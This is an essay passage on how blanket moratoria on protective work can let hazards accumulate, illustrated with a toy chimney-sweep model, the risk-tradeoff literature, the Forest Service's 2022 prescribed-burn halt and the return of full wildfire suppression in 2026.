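# Blanket moratoria on safety work: when a pause lets hazards build up and raises total risk

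## What a blanket moratorium is and how danger can grow during one

A moratorium is a temporary ban on an activity. Governments, companies and groups of scientists have imposed moratoria on nuclear tests, experiments with dangerous viruses and controlled burns in forests, and many people have called for one on training more powerful AI models. Usually the activity has hurt someone, or plausibly could, and the people in charge stop all of it while they work out what to do.

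A *blanket moratorium* covers a whole class of activity, whatever the risk of each instance. This makes it quick to announce and easy to enforce, since nobody has to decide which instances are safe enough. But the class may include work that keeps a danger small. If that work stops, the danger grows for as long as the ban lasts, and a long enough ban can do more harm than it prevents.

Suppose most houses in a town have wood stoves. Soot and tar collect in the chimneys, and a thick layer can catch fire. Sweeps climb up and brush it out, though they occasionally fall off roofs. Sweeping is a *protective activity*, meaning work that lowers a danger, even if the work carries some risk of its own. After a bad fall in May, the council bans all work on roofs until it has reviewed the rules.

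The tar in the town's chimneys is the *hazard stock*, the amount of danger that has accumulated at a given time. In a forest the stock would be dry brush, and in an epidemic it would be unvaccinated children. In debates about AI it is sometimes a "compute overhang", the chips and data centres that pile up while a ban restricts training and allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards. The *backlog* is the chimneys that came due for sweeping during the ban and still need it afterwards. If the council lifts the ban in September, the sweeps will not have climbed a roof for four months, their ladders will have stood in a damp shed, and every household will want an appointment before the first frost. The *restart risk* is the extra danger of resuming work under these conditions. The council could have avoided much of this with an *exemption*, a rule that lets named protective work continue during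 the moratorium, such as sweeping by crews who wear harnesses.

A ban on all roof work stops jobs that affect safety in different ways. Fitting satellite dishes puts people at risk of falling and makes no chimney safer. The ban removes that risk while it lasts, and the only drawback is worse television reception. Inspecting a flue with a camera lowered from a lift platform endangers almost nobody and finds chimneys that are about to catch fire, so banning it makes the town less safe. Sweeping both creates danger and removes it. Without sweeping, the town has fewer falls and more fires, and nobody can tell which effect is larger without counting. The US Forest Service faced a similar choice in 2022, when it halted all its prescribed burns, which are fires set on purpose to remove fuel, for 90 days.

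### Risk trade-offs

Researchers have studied how protecting against one danger can increase another, mostly in the context of American health and environmental rules. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener collected case studies of measures with harmful side effects, such as air pollution controls that produced hazardous solid waste. They call the danger a measure is meant to reduce the *target risk*, and the chance of harm from the measure itself the *countervailing risk*.

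They also sort the side effects by whether the new risk is the same type as the old one and whether it affects the same people. In the town, if the idle sweeps take scaffolding jobs and fall off the scaffolding, that is a risk offset (same type, same people). If they drive delivery vans and crash, it is a risk substitution (different type, same people). If householders climb up with a brush themselves and fall, it is a risk transfer (same type, different people). If the householders' chimneys catch fire, it is a risk transformation (different type, different people).

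Transformations are easy to overlook because the ban harms people other than those who asked for it. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives several reasons why regulators neglect side effects. Agencies specialise in one hazard each, people attend to some hazards more than others, vocal interest groups distort decisions, and analysis takes time and money. He compares regulation with medicine, where doctors more or less accept that treatment sometimes injures and try to manage it. His figures on early American airbags show that the balance between lives saved and lives lost can vary widely even within one device. Driver-side bags had saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side bags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children.

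Wiener thinks that risk regulation had almost certainly helped more than it hurt over the previous three decades, and he does not conclude that regulators should do less. He wants them to maximize the risk a measure removes minus the risk it adds, after allowing for the cost of working this out. The best design lowers both risks, such as an airbag that can protect adults without harming children. In the town, the equivalent would be an exemption for harnessed sweeps.

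One criticism of this way of thinking is that most of the claimed trade-offs do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed numerous cases from the literature and judged that only a few were real trade-offs. In many of the cases a safer alternative had been available at the time, and in some the claimed side effect had never occurred. Graham and Wiener replied the same year that the critics had chosen their sample badly and had wrongly dismissed several cases, according to Lofstedt and Schlag (2016) in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*. One of these cases, which a federal court had discussed at length, was the claim that a ban on asbestos brake linings would cause deaths on the road.

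Whoever is right about brake linings, the criticism sets a sensible standard for moratoria. A claim that a moratorium backfired needs evidence that the danger did build up and that no substitute was available to stop it, because plausible stories about how a ban could backfire are easy to invent.

The other complaint is that people use the argument selectively, against regulation. Rascoff and Revesz pointed out in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002) that the method counts a rule's bad side effects and leaves out the good ones. For instance, tighter limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to clean the air, but they also significantly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who looks only for countervailing risks will miss such benefits and think worse of regulation than the facts justify.

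They also describe a case in which the side effect was real in principle and tiny in practice. Industry groups had challenged new limits on ozone near the ground, because ozone screens out some ultraviolet light and so protects against skin cancer and cataracts. In 1999 a federal appeals court told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider this. The agency did, and in 2001 it proposed to keep its limits, having found the extra harm negligible next to the health benefits. (Two economists thought that it had given the evidence too little weight.)

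The suspicion has a political history. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of Graham and Wiener's book, reports that the head of the EPA under President Clinton struck the word "risk" from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly at the request of environmental leaders. Graham later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, which many people regarded as hostile to regulation. Lofstedt and Schlag concede that the charge is partly true, since most published cases are about added risks. They also note that the main proponents, including Wiener, have repeatedly said that analysts should count side effects of both kinds.

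Selective counting continues. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The new rule containing the change still puts figures on the costs to industry. The agency says that the estimates of benefits are too uncertain and that it still considers health in other ways. Revesz, interviewed for the piece, objected that benefits without a number are easier to ignore.

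To assess a moratorium fairly, the council should add up the fires its ban causes, the falls it prevents, and any good side effects. For example, nervous householders might burn less wood that year.

In most of the standard examples, the harm does not grow over time. Rascoff and Revesz mention the ban on cyclamates, artificial sweeteners suspected of causing cancer. The ban drove consumers to saccharin, which came under the same suspicion. Lofstedt and Schlag describe a British ban on reusable instruments for removing tonsils. Regulators feared that the instruments might spread the human form of mad cow disease, so surgeons switched to disposable ones. Several hundred patients bled excessively and one died, and the regulators withdrew the ban in less than a year. In both cases the harm came from the substitute. It began on the first day, stayed about the same from month to month, and ended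 when people went back to the old product. Harm from a growing stock of hazards instead starts at almost nothing, gets worse every month, and continues after the ban is over.

### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

Engineers who study how machines fail use a measure that can also compare a danger that shrinks during a pause with one that grows. This measure, the *hazard rate*, is the chance per month that a harm happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, compares it to a car's speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next. The *cumulative hazard*, written H, is the hazard rate added up over time, as distance is speed added up over time. The probability that the harm has happened by the end of that time is 1 - e^(-H).

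If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability of harm is about 11 percent. It is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk of a first harm applies only if no harm has happened yet. The correction is trivial here but matters when the danger is large. At 10 percent a month, H would be 1.2 and the probability would be 70 percent, whereas adding the monthly rates would give an impossible 120 percent.

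The rate can also change over time. If it climbs steadily from 1 percent a month to 3 percent over the year, H doubles to 0.24 and the probability of harm rises to 21 percent. Machines that wear out follow this pattern. In the NIST chapter's example, about 30 percent of fuel pumps fail within five years. Under its formula, the cumulative hazard for the fifth year alone is roughly three times that for the first, so an estimate based only on the first year would badly understate the risk from neglect.

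During a moratorium the hazard rate can rise in several ways. The hazard can accumulate, as tar does in every chimney in use during a ban on sweeping. Undone work piles up, and people rush it when the ban ends. Skills and monitoring decay, because sweeps get out of practice and nobody is on the roof to notice a cracked flue. Mild events that would have reduced the danger stop happening, as when fire crews put out every small blaze and the unburned brush is left to fuel a big one. The time left to respond also shrinks, since the frost will arrive in October whether or not the council has finished its review.

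### A simple model of a pause

The following model is only an illustration of how long the council's ban can last before it does more harm than good. Its numbers are made up, and its sweeps are much clumsier than real ones.

Suppose that r = 100 chimneys come due for sweeping every month and that the sweeps normally clean all of them, so the number of overdue chimneys stays level. Each overdue chimney causes c = 0.001 units of expected harm a month, where one unit is one serious injury. A thousand overdue chimneys would therefore cause one serious injury a month on average.

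Now the ban begins and lasts d months. The number of overdue chimneys grows by r = 100 a month until it reaches r × d. When the sweeps return, they have to keep up with the 100 chimneys that come due each month, and with overtime they can clean another k = 50. The backlog therefore takes r × d / k months to clear, which is twice as long as the ban.

On a graph, the number of overdue chimneys goes up in a straight line and comes down in a straight line, which makes a triangle. Its height is r × d, its base is d + r × d / k, and its area is the total number of months that chimneys spent overdue. Multiplying the area by c gives

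extra harm = (c r d² / 2)(1 + r/k)

With these numbers, that is 0.15 × d², so a 3-month ban causes an expected 1.35 extra injuries and a 6-month ban causes 5.4. Expected injuries are the hazard rate added up over time, so 1.35 is also the cumulative hazard. If the injuries are independent of each other, the chance that a 3-month ban causes at least one is 1 - e^(-1.35), or 74 percent.

Traffic engineers know the triangle well. LibreTexts' *Queueing* presents the total delay in a queue as the area between the curve of arrivals and the curve of departures. Chien and Chowdhury (2000), in *Simulation-Based Estimates of Delays at Freeway Work Zones*, give the standard formula for delay when roadworks narrow a motorway. Setting the capacity of the narrowed stretch to zero turns it into the formula above (without the c). They also say that the standard formula always underestimates real delays,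 in part because it leaves out the time drivers lose as they approach the queue. A poster from Delft, *Stochastic Incident Duration*, likewise finds that delay grows with the square of the time a road is blocked, and faster still once the queue spills over onto other roads. Chimney work differs from traffic, but restarting it also involves frictions, such as retraining and quarrels over who goes first, so the model's figure for extra harm is probably too low, if anything.

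If the sweeps work the same way after the ban as before it, the ban postpones their injuries but does not prevent them. If sweeping causes a = 0.6 injuries a month, a 3-month ban means 1.8 fewer injuries while it lasts. But the sweeps still have to climb those roofs later to clear the backlog, and they will fall as often as before.

The gain comes from what the council learns. Suppose its review finds a way to prevent a share q of the falls, and suppose one counts the benefit over T months from the start of the ban. Then the gain is q a T. If the review removes 10 percent of the falls and the horizon is 60 months, this is 0.1 × 0.6 × 60 = 3.6 injuries. If the review takes two months, the balance for bans of different lengths looks like this:

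| Length of ban (months) | Chimneys overdue at the end | Months to catch up | Extra harm | Gain minus extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 0.60 | +3.00 |
| 3 | 300 | 6 | 1.35 | +2.25 |
| 4.9 | 490 | 9.8 | 3.60 | 0 |
| 6 | 600 | 12 | 5.40 | -1.80 |
| 9 | 900 | 18 | 12.15 | -8.55 |

The break-even point is about 4.9 months. Extra harm grows with the square of the ban's length, so doubling the length quadruples the harm. The third month adds 0.75 injuries and the sixth adds 1.65. The benefit stops growing once the review is done, so extending the ban past that day only adds harm. If the review finds nothing, q is zero and a ban of any length only adds harm.

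The table makes even the two-month ban look better than it should, because the council might have held the same review while the sweeps kept working. Two more months of sweeping under the old rules would have caused 0.12 injuries, but the town would have avoided the 0.6 that the ban caused. For a two-month review, stopping work is safer than continuing only if the review goes on to remove more than half of the falls. The case for a pause is therefore much stronger when the activity has a large, fixable fault than when the review will only make minor changes to the rules. It is also stronger if investigators cannot do their job while the work continues.

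If the council exempts half of the sweeping from the ban, the backlog grows half as fast and takes half as long to clear. The extra harm falls by two thirds, and the break-even point moves to a little over eight months. The council could do better still by exempting the dirtiest chimneys or the most careful crews.

Other changes to the model make the ban more harmful. In the model all overdue chimneys are equally dangerous, but a chimney that has waited six months is presumably more dangerous than one that has waited a week. If the danger of each grows in proportion to the wait, the extra harm grows with the cube of the ban's length, so doubling the length multiplies the extra harm by eight. Cutting spare capacity from 50 extra chimneys a month in overtime to 10 also lowers the break-even point from 4.9 months to about 2.6.

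If the sweeps have no spare capacity, the town never clears the backlog. They still handle only 100 chimneys a month, so after a 3-month ban 300 chimneys are always overdue and every household gets its sweep three months late. The extra harm over the 60 months is then 17.55 injuries, compared with 1.35 when the sweeps could catch up. The town avoids the falls that the missed sweeping would have caused, and together with the review's improvements this prevents about 5.2 injuries. The extra harm rises roughly in proportion to the length of the ban rather than its square, but it keeps growing for as long as the backlog remains. On these numbers, the longest ban that breaks even is about 20 days.

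## The 90-day halt to prescribed burning in US national forests, 2022

Dead wood, fallen needles, brush and crowded young trees build up as fuel in a forest, much as tar builds up in a chimney. A century of putting out fires has left many American forests with far more of this fuel than they used to hold. The US Forest Service, which manages 193 million acres (about 78 million hectares) of national forest and grassland, removes some of the fuel with saws and burns some deliberately.

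### How a prescribed burn works

Crews use two main kinds of prescribed burn. In a *broadcast burn*, they light an area of several acres or more and keep the fire inside a boundary. In a *pile burn*, they heap up branches and treetops, often left over from thinning, and burn the heaps. A later wildfire has less fuel on treated ground and tends to stay low, where firefighters can stop it. In an untreated forest, it can climb through the small trees into the canopy and become a crown fire, which spreads fast and is hard to contain.

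A prescribed burn's protection wears off as plants grow back, so crews have to burn the same land repeatedly. The protection lasts about 5 years in southeastern pine forests and 10 or more in the dry conifer forests of the West, according to *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

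Planning a burn can take years. After an environmental analysis, a *burn boss*, who leads the crew, writes a plan. It includes a "prescription", the range of temperature, humidity, wind and fuel moisture in which the crew may light the fire. The burn must then wait for a "burn window", when the weather fits and enough firefighters are free. On the day, the burn boss goes through a checklist, lights a small test fire in a representative spot, and continues if it burns as expected. The plan also lists backup crews to call if the fire gets away. Managers can then declare it a wildfire, which lets them order more firefighters and aircraft. GAO counts these declarations as escapes.

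Prescribed fires rarely escape. The U.S. Forest Service's *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022) reports that the agency lights about 4,500 prescribed fires a year on about 1.3 million acres, and that 99.84 percent go to plan. The other 0.16 percent is about seven escapes a year. GAO's count is lower, at 43 escapes in almost 50,000 burns from 2012 to 2021, or about four a year.

The number of escapes is a poor guide to the danger, because most of them are small. The median escape on GAO's list burned 68 acres outside its planned boundary. All 43 together burned about 90,000 acres, three quarters of that in five escapes. One very bad fire can therefore outweigh a decade of ordinary ones, as happened in 2022.

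### Two burns that became one wildfire

The Las Dispensas burn was meant to protect Gallinas Creek, a stream in the Santa Fe National Forest that supplies drinking water to about 17,000 people in and around Las Vegas, New Mexico. After a wildfire in the next valley in 2000, ash and sediment had washed into the town's waterworks. The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of what went wrong.

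The crew lit its test fire at 11:34 on 6 April 2022, and an hour later the burn boss judged it a success. But the test fire was on a knob with little fuel. Other parts of the unit held heavy debris that contractors had cut the previous summer while clearing the fire line. When the flames reached the debris, whole trees caught fire and threw embers over the line. By 16:15 the crew faced more new fires than it could contain, and the backup crews were in Taos at an annual training exercise. About half an hour later the managers declared a wildfire and named it Hermits Peak.

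The air was also drier than the plan allowed. The prescription set a minimum humidity of 12 percent, and the forecast for the day ranged from 9 to 13 percent. Two members of Congress, Westerman and Newhouse (2022), complained that the agency had gone ahead despite this forecast and a severe drought. The reviewers nevertheless concluded that the crew had followed its approved plan, which suggests that the plan itself was inadequate.

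The other burn began in January, when crews from the same ranger district lit piles of wood in Gallinas Canyon with snow on the ground. The piles smouldered through the winter and broke out in April as the Calf Canyon fire, which merged with the Hermits Peak fire, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022*. The combined fire became the largest in New Mexico's history. It burned more than 340,000 acres, nearly four times the area burned by all 43 escapes of the previous decade combined, and destroyed at least 160 homes and more than 900 other structures.

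A third fire that spring, Cerro Pelado, came within a few miles of Los Alamos and its nuclear weapons laboratory. The Forest Service did not acknowledge until July 2023 that one of its pile burns had started that fire too (Associated Press, *US Forest Service burn started wildfire that nearly reached Los Alamos*, 2023).

### The halt and the seven conditions

On 20 May 2022 Randy Moore, the chief of the Forest Service, ordered a 90-day halt to all prescribed burning in the national forests while a team reviewed the programme. The halt applied regardless of local conditions, to a damp forest in Minnesota as much as to a dry one in New Mexico. The team finished on time, but in mid-August Moore told staff that he needed until early September to consult his superiors and decide (Moore 2022, *Agency prescribed fire pause update*). He announced on 8 September that burning could resume, so the halt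 lasted 111 days.

Moore attached seven conditions:

1. Staff check every burn plan against current conditions before using it, and a manager certifies it afresh.
2. Briefings before a burn include more people and follow a standard format.
3. Managers authorise burning one day at a time. Previously one authorisation could last up to a year.
4. On site, the burn boss confirms in writing that conditions still match the authorisation, and considers whether fatigue, inexperience or pressure is affecting anyone's judgement. For burns of moderate or high complexity, backup crews must be able to arrive within 30 minutes.
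5. A manager is present in the forest for every high-complexity burn and for 30 to 40 percent of moderate ones.
6. Before a forest resumes burning, its supervisor goes through the review's findings with everyone involved.
7. One official at national level keeps track of progress.

Several of the new rules closely match the failures at Las Dispensas. The burn plan dated from 2019, and a manager re-approved it in October 2021 although it did not account for the new debris. The authorisation to light the fire covered all of April. New Mexico's governor found it "very difficult to understand" how officials could keep re-approving an old plan without allowing for drought (Office of the Governor of New Mexico, *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn*, 2022). The new rules would have required someone to review the plan again, and then to decide on the morning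 of 6 April whether that day was suitable.

The conditions fit pile burns less well. Pile burns caused two of the three New Mexico fires and 16 of the 43 earlier escapes. Planners had rated 12 of those 16 burns as low-complexity, and the rules on backup crews and the presence of managers do not cover such burns. By early 2024 one region was drafting a proposal to relax the daily authorisations for piles as well. Safeguards that depend on the rating also fail when planners rate a burn's complexity too low, as the reviewers found they had done for Las Dispensas.

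The conditions also add work for staff who were already scarce. In all four national forests GAO examined, officials said they generally had too few qualified managers for the daily authorisations and site visits. Three of the four regions set up a virtual desk to find managers who could stand in, and one got permission to try longer response times for backup crews at low-risk burns. In Inside Climate News' *The US Forest Service Planned to Increase Burning to Prevent Wildfires* (2022), Bill Tripp, who directs environmental policy for the Karuk Tribe in California, said he was seeing more delays and administrative rules than measures to make burning easier. If he is right, the conditions may eventually delay more burning than the halt did.

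### How much burning the halt delayed

Moore said the halt would have "minimal impact", because the agency does more than 90 percent of its burning between September and May. This seems about right. If the agency burns 1.3 million acres a year, it burns fewer than 130,000 in June, July and August. The halt also covered 19 days outside those months. At the average daily rate for the burning season, which is probably too high for those days, they would add another 80,000 acres. The backlog was therefore at most about 210,000 acres, or two months' work. A halt of the same length beginning in October would have delayed burning on around 475,000 acres.

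Hot or dry weather would have prevented some of those summer burns anyway. A local Forest Service spokesperson told the Oregon television station KTVZ that her staff were used to suitable conditions for burning coming and going. She said they would have liked to burn more that spring, but the halt would not change the wildfire season.

The annual totals do not show a dip either. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so the halt fell near the end of fiscal 2022.

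| Fiscal year | Acres treated by all methods | Acres treated with fire |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | up to 3 million a year | 1.4 million a year on average |
| 2022 | 3.21 million | 2.05 million, including useful wildfires |
| 2023 | 4.35 million | 1.95 million |

The 2022 figures come from the U.S. Forest Service's *Barriers to Prescribed Fire Implementation, Possible Solutions*. They include wildfires that the agency counted because they served the same purpose as a prescribed burn, so the apparent fall in burning from 2022 to 2023 may not be real. The totals rule out a collapse in burning, but Congress had also given the agency much more money, which could hide a loss of one or two hundred thousand acres.

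The harm done by the delay is harder to estimate. The chimney model assumes a known expected harm per month for each overdue chimney, but nobody has an equivalent figure for forests. When Congress asked the Forest Service how much of the 2021 wildfire damage more prescribed burning could have prevented, the agency declined to give an estimate, calling the calculation "highly complex and speculative". But a delay from July to November is short for an acre whose treatment lasts 5 or 10 years, and the fuel that grows in those four months is trivial compared with what has built up over a century.

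The delay may be a bigger problem than this suggests, because in the model a backlog lasts indefinitely if the workers have no spare capacity, and the Forest Service has little. The agency names a shortage of trained staff as the main barrier to burning more, and its burn crews are mostly the same people who fight wildfires. The 210,000 acres also added to an already very large backlog. In January 2022, the agency had announced that it wanted to treat up to 20 million extra acres of national forest within ten years.

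### The rush to catch up after earlier stoppages

The case also offers evidence, from stoppages before 2022, of what happens when people rush back to delayed work. A government shutdown sent most Forest Service employees home from December 2018 to February 2019. From September 2019 to October 2020, a court injunction to protect the Mexican spotted owl restricted thinning and burning throughout the agency's southwestern region. The pandemic sent most employees home again in March 2020.

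The U.S. Forest Service's national review team reviewed reports on escaped burns from the past 20 years or more. Its list of contributing factors begins with pressure to get work done, and the team added that furloughs and the pandemic had made employees feel more urgency to catch up. The team did not report how many escapes involved such pressure, or how many of those followed a stoppage.

The U.S. Forest Service's review of Las Dispensas makes the same point about that fire more directly. According to its summary, managers and the burn boss expected to start catching up after two years of delays, which it attributes to shutdowns, the pandemic and the owl rules. These expectations, together with a narrow window when the crew was free and the weather looked suitable, "led to acceptance of unforeseen risk". By the review's chronology, the region-wide injunction had held up the project even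 though the next unit to be burned lay outside the owl's designated habitat.

Later in the document, the detailed findings state only that employees perceived pressure to "accomplish the mission", and that this *may* have led them to take more risk. The closing list of main findings omits pressure and cites broken weather stations, dry foliage, heavy fuel and too few firefighters. The crew also did not seem to be in much of a rush. Staff had called the burn off in March because of snow and wet roads, and on the day of the burn the supervisors agreed to be patient and to stop for the evening with the unit unfinished. Haste does not explain why a handheld instrument overstated the humidity. A pile burn in the same watershed had also escaped in January 2018, before any of the stoppages.

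A stoppage can make restarting riskier even if nobody hurries, because plans go out of date. Staff wrote the Las Dispensas plan in 2019 and used it in 2022, after the debris had gone down and new grass had grown late in the 2021 season. Delays presumably explain some of the plan's errors, but not all of them, since it had also missed the grass that grew after crews thinned the forest in 2008.

GAO's auditors sorted the causes of the 43 escapes into five groups: planning, weather forecasts, execution, staffing and pressure to burn. In one case, staff objected to late changes in the plan but felt they had to go ahead. However, the pressure GAO describes comes largely from acreage targets, expiring funding and the fear that a missed window means waiting until the next season, all of which would exist even if the agency had never stopped work.

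GAO's list of escapes offers only weak evidence that crews were racing to catch up after the stoppages. Escapes rose from 1 in 2019 to 4 in 2020 and 9 in 2021, which fits that explanation, but there were also 8 in 2018, before the stoppages began. Even if escapes had occurred at random at the average rate of 4.3 a year, the chance of at least one year with nine or more would have been better than one in four. The list does not give the number of burns in each year, so it cannot show whether burning became riskier or crews simply did more of it.

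This is decent evidence that catching up on delayed work can make a burn more dangerous, but it is poor evidence of how much. It comes from Forest Service employees, who had some reason to blame outside causes such as a government shutdown, a court order and the pandemic. But they also blamed their own managers' expectations, which was less convenient to admit.

If the mechanism is real, the 2022 halt could have triggered it again. After the halt, the agency had a target of 4 million acres for fiscal 2023, more than it had ever treated, and it exceeded that target. Under the fourth condition, burn bosses are asked to consider whether they are under pressure, but a burn boss under pressure may not judge this reliably.

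### Whether the halt was worth it

Many fire experts thought the halt was a setback, and some told Inside Climate News that it should have been regional. The drought in the Southwest was a good reason to stop burning there, but a much weaker reason to stop in forests a thousand miles away. But a burn also escaped in Colorado that May, which showed that the problem extended beyond New Mexico, and some of the faults reviewers found, such as outdated plans and poor briefings, were national. Ann Bartuska, a former director of forest management at the agency, thought the pause was a good idea and called standing down "the simplest thing, even if it's a hard thing to do".

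The halt's summer timing limited both its harm and its direct benefit. Fewer than 450 burns normally take place in the three summer months. Those would lead to 0.7 escapes at the agency's escape rate, or 0.4 at GAO's. The expected number for 2022 was probably higher because of the drought, but the halt most likely prevented one escape or none. It also could not prevent escapes from piles that were already smouldering.

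Most of the benefit must therefore come from the seven conditions, which the agency could have imposed, after the same review, without stopping work. That hardly matters for a summer halt, which interrupted very little burning, though it would have been a strong argument against a winter one. A visible stop may also have helped keep the public willing to accept burning at all. The last three weeks are the hardest to defend, because the review was complete and the autumn season was starting. The halt probably did slightly more good than harm, mainly because little was at stake either way.

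That judgement would change if it turned out that the conditions had made burning much safer or had made no difference. GAO's counts end in 2021, before the conditions took effect, so they cannot show whether either is true. Even if the conditions halved the number of escapes, from about four a year to two, it would take years to distinguish the improvement from luck, and longer to learn whether the conditions had made a fire like Hermits Peak less likely. GAO also recommended that the agency, which has mostly counted acres, measure how much its work reduces wildfire risk. GAO lists this and its three other recommendations as still open.

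## A century of putting out every forest fire, and its return in 2026

The 2022 halt kept prescribed fire out of the national forests for 111 days, but for much of the twentieth century the Forest Service tried to keep out all fire. Under this policy, called *full suppression*, crews attack every wildfire and try to put it out while it is small. They usually succeed against mild fires and often fail against extreme ones, so in practice the policy is a standing ban on low-intensity fire. Unlike a moratorium, it had no planned end, and fuel accumulated for decades.

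In this case, fire itself is the safety work that the moratorium stops. A lightning fire that burns slowly through the undergrowth removes fuel for free, though it fills the valley with smoke and occasionally becomes more destructive. Prescribed burning is exempt from the ban, but it has never covered more than a small part of the land that used to burn.

### From the 10 a.m. rule to the orders of 2026

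In 1910 a wildfire known as the Big Burn covered more than 3 million acres along the border of Montana and Idaho in 36 hours. It killed at least 85 people and destroyed five towns. The Forest Service reasoned that it could prevent another such disaster by putting out every fire quickly. In the 1930s it adopted the *10 a.m. rule*, under which crews had to extinguish any fire by 10 a.m. on the day after someone reported it. (KPBS's *What is the 10 a.m. rule?* (2026) dates the rule to 1933, and Associated Press' *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (2026) to 1935.)

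Fire researchers began to notice the build-up of fuel in the 1960s. The agency relaxed the rule in 1971 to let some fires burn, and abandoned it in 1978. By then the rule had also become too expensive to maintain, according to Colorado Politics' *Firefighters' deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy* (2026).

After that, managers could let a fire burn under supervision if it threatened nobody, but they did not always feel free to. Johanna Nosal, who worked as a forester for the Forest Service for 15 years, told Becker, Alonzo and colleagues (2026) in *The Trump administration upended how the West fights wildfires* that pretty much every administration had at least one year when it wanted all fires under control as soon as possible. They also cite a 2023 Forest Service analysis, which found that when the agency did hold back from a fire, it did so far more often for firefighters'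 safety than for the health of the forest.

In January 2026 the Interior Department, which runs the national parks and other public lands, merged its firefighters into a new U.S. Wildland Fire Service. On 8 April the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, issued a memo ordering a "presumption of a full suppression strategy applied to every wildfire" on the department's land (quoted in Richards, 2026, *Burgum's wildfire mandate*). After a certain point in the fire season, the memo also requires crews to put out any prescribed fires still burning and to get explicit approval before lighting new ones, according to NPR's *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI*.

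The Forest Service, which is part of a different department, Agriculture, issued its own instructions. Its *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) requires full suppression of every unplanned fire. It allows prescribed burning to continue, but involves the agency's leaders in the decisions once the national preparedness level reaches 3 on a scale of 5.

Tom Schultz, the agency's chief, denies that this revives the 10 a.m. rule. Crews have no deadline, and they may use indirect tactics, such as falling back to a ridge, when a direct attack is too dangerous. In his memo, Burgum also tells managers to consider firefighters' safety and the probability of success. A change in who decides may matter more in the long run. Brian Fennessy, who directs the new fire service, says its fire officials now have the final say on whether a fire may burn. Land managers used to make that decision, and they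 have more reason to care what the forest will look like in twenty years.

The agencies' case rests mainly on the conditions of 2026. The West was abnormally hot and dry, and from 18 July the country was at the highest preparedness level and some requests for crews and equipment went unanswered. Adrienne Freeman, a Forest Service spokesperson, told Becker and colleagues that nobody would choose to let a fire burn in those conditions, because if it turned bad there would probably be no one to send. Schultz also points to 2025, when national forests had the most new fires since 2016 but the area burned was nearly half the ten-year average. That is some evidence that fast attack works, but the weather may explain much of it, and one year's total doesn't show the effect on later years.

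Critics reply that more suppression would gain little. The four Interior agencies that supplied the new service's firefighters were already extinguishing 98 percent of their fires, as the Associated Press notes, and some of the most destructive fires grow too fast for anyone to stop. Bobbie Scopa, a firefighter for 45 years, estimates that full suppression would take another 30,000 to 40,000 federal firefighters and says it would still fail.

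Attacking every fire also puts crews in danger. On 27 June, flames overran five members of a helicopter crew sent to a remote part of Colorado to put out fires that were still small, and four died. Timothy Ingalsbee, a former federal firefighter, asked what had been at risk there that justified sending them. His question is fair, but we can't tell from this accident whether the policy is more dangerous than the old one. Fourteen firefighters died in a single Colorado fire in 1994, when managers had more freedom to let fires burn.

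### How fuel builds up

The conifer forests of the Sierra Nevada used to burn at low intensity every 5 to 20 years. Such a fire consumes needles, fallen branches and most of the seedlings, but leaves the big trees alive. If a crew puts it out, the litter stays on the ground and the seedlings survive. After a few decades, the seedlings grow into a layer of small trees beneath the old ones. This layer is called *ladder fuel*, and it makes a crown fire possible.

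Putting out a forest fire lets fuel build up, which makes the next fire hotter and harder to stop. David Calkin, a former Forest Service researcher, calls this the fire paradox. If crews stop the next fire too, the fuel keeps growing, but a fire they fail to stop may kill old trees that had survived many mild ones. Bigger fires also occupy the crews who would otherwise be burning off fuel, so even more of it builds up.

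Fuel builds up slowly. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) use a rate of 36 kilograms per hectare per year for one class of dead wood, in a forest with about 11 tonnes per hectare. At that rate, the fuel increases by 0.3 percent a year, or about 16 percent in fifty years. Live saplings add to this, and recently burned ground regains its fuel faster.

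### Suppression bias

Suppression can also make the typical wildfire more severe even when the amount of fuel stays the same. If 100 fires start in a season, 90 might start in cool or damp weather and burn mildly, while 10 start in hot wind and burn severely. If crews put out 81 of the mild fires but only one of the severe ones, 9 of the 18 fires that escape are severe, so the share of severe fires rises from 10 to 50 percent. Kreider and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. It appears as soon as crews start putting out the mild fires and would disappear as soon as they stopped, whereas accumulated fuel would remain.

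Almost every forest is protected from fire, so the researchers could not measure the bias directly and simulated it instead. They generated 1,000 random ignitions, each with its own weather, and ran each one under five policies. Under the first, with no suppression, the fire burned until the weather or the end of the season stopped it. Under the next three, which increased in strength, crews reached the fire after four hours, two hours or one hour, and then suppressed its weaker parts more than its stronger ones. Under the fifth, which they call *progressive suppression*, crews skipped the initial attack and then concentrated on the more intense parts of the fire.

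The researchers repeated this at 25 levels of dryness to imitate 240 years of climate change and, separately, at 25 levels of fuel to imitate 240 years of fuel accumulation. With 40 repetitions, each set of simulations included 5 million fires.

Under maximum suppression, the average wildfire burned more than twice as large a share of its area at high severity as it did with no suppression. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the area burned, compared with 4 percent when nobody fought them. (The real American figure is 98 percent.) Burned area also grew much faster as conditions worsened:

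| Years for burned area to double | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| As fuel accumulates | 94 | 19 | 133 |

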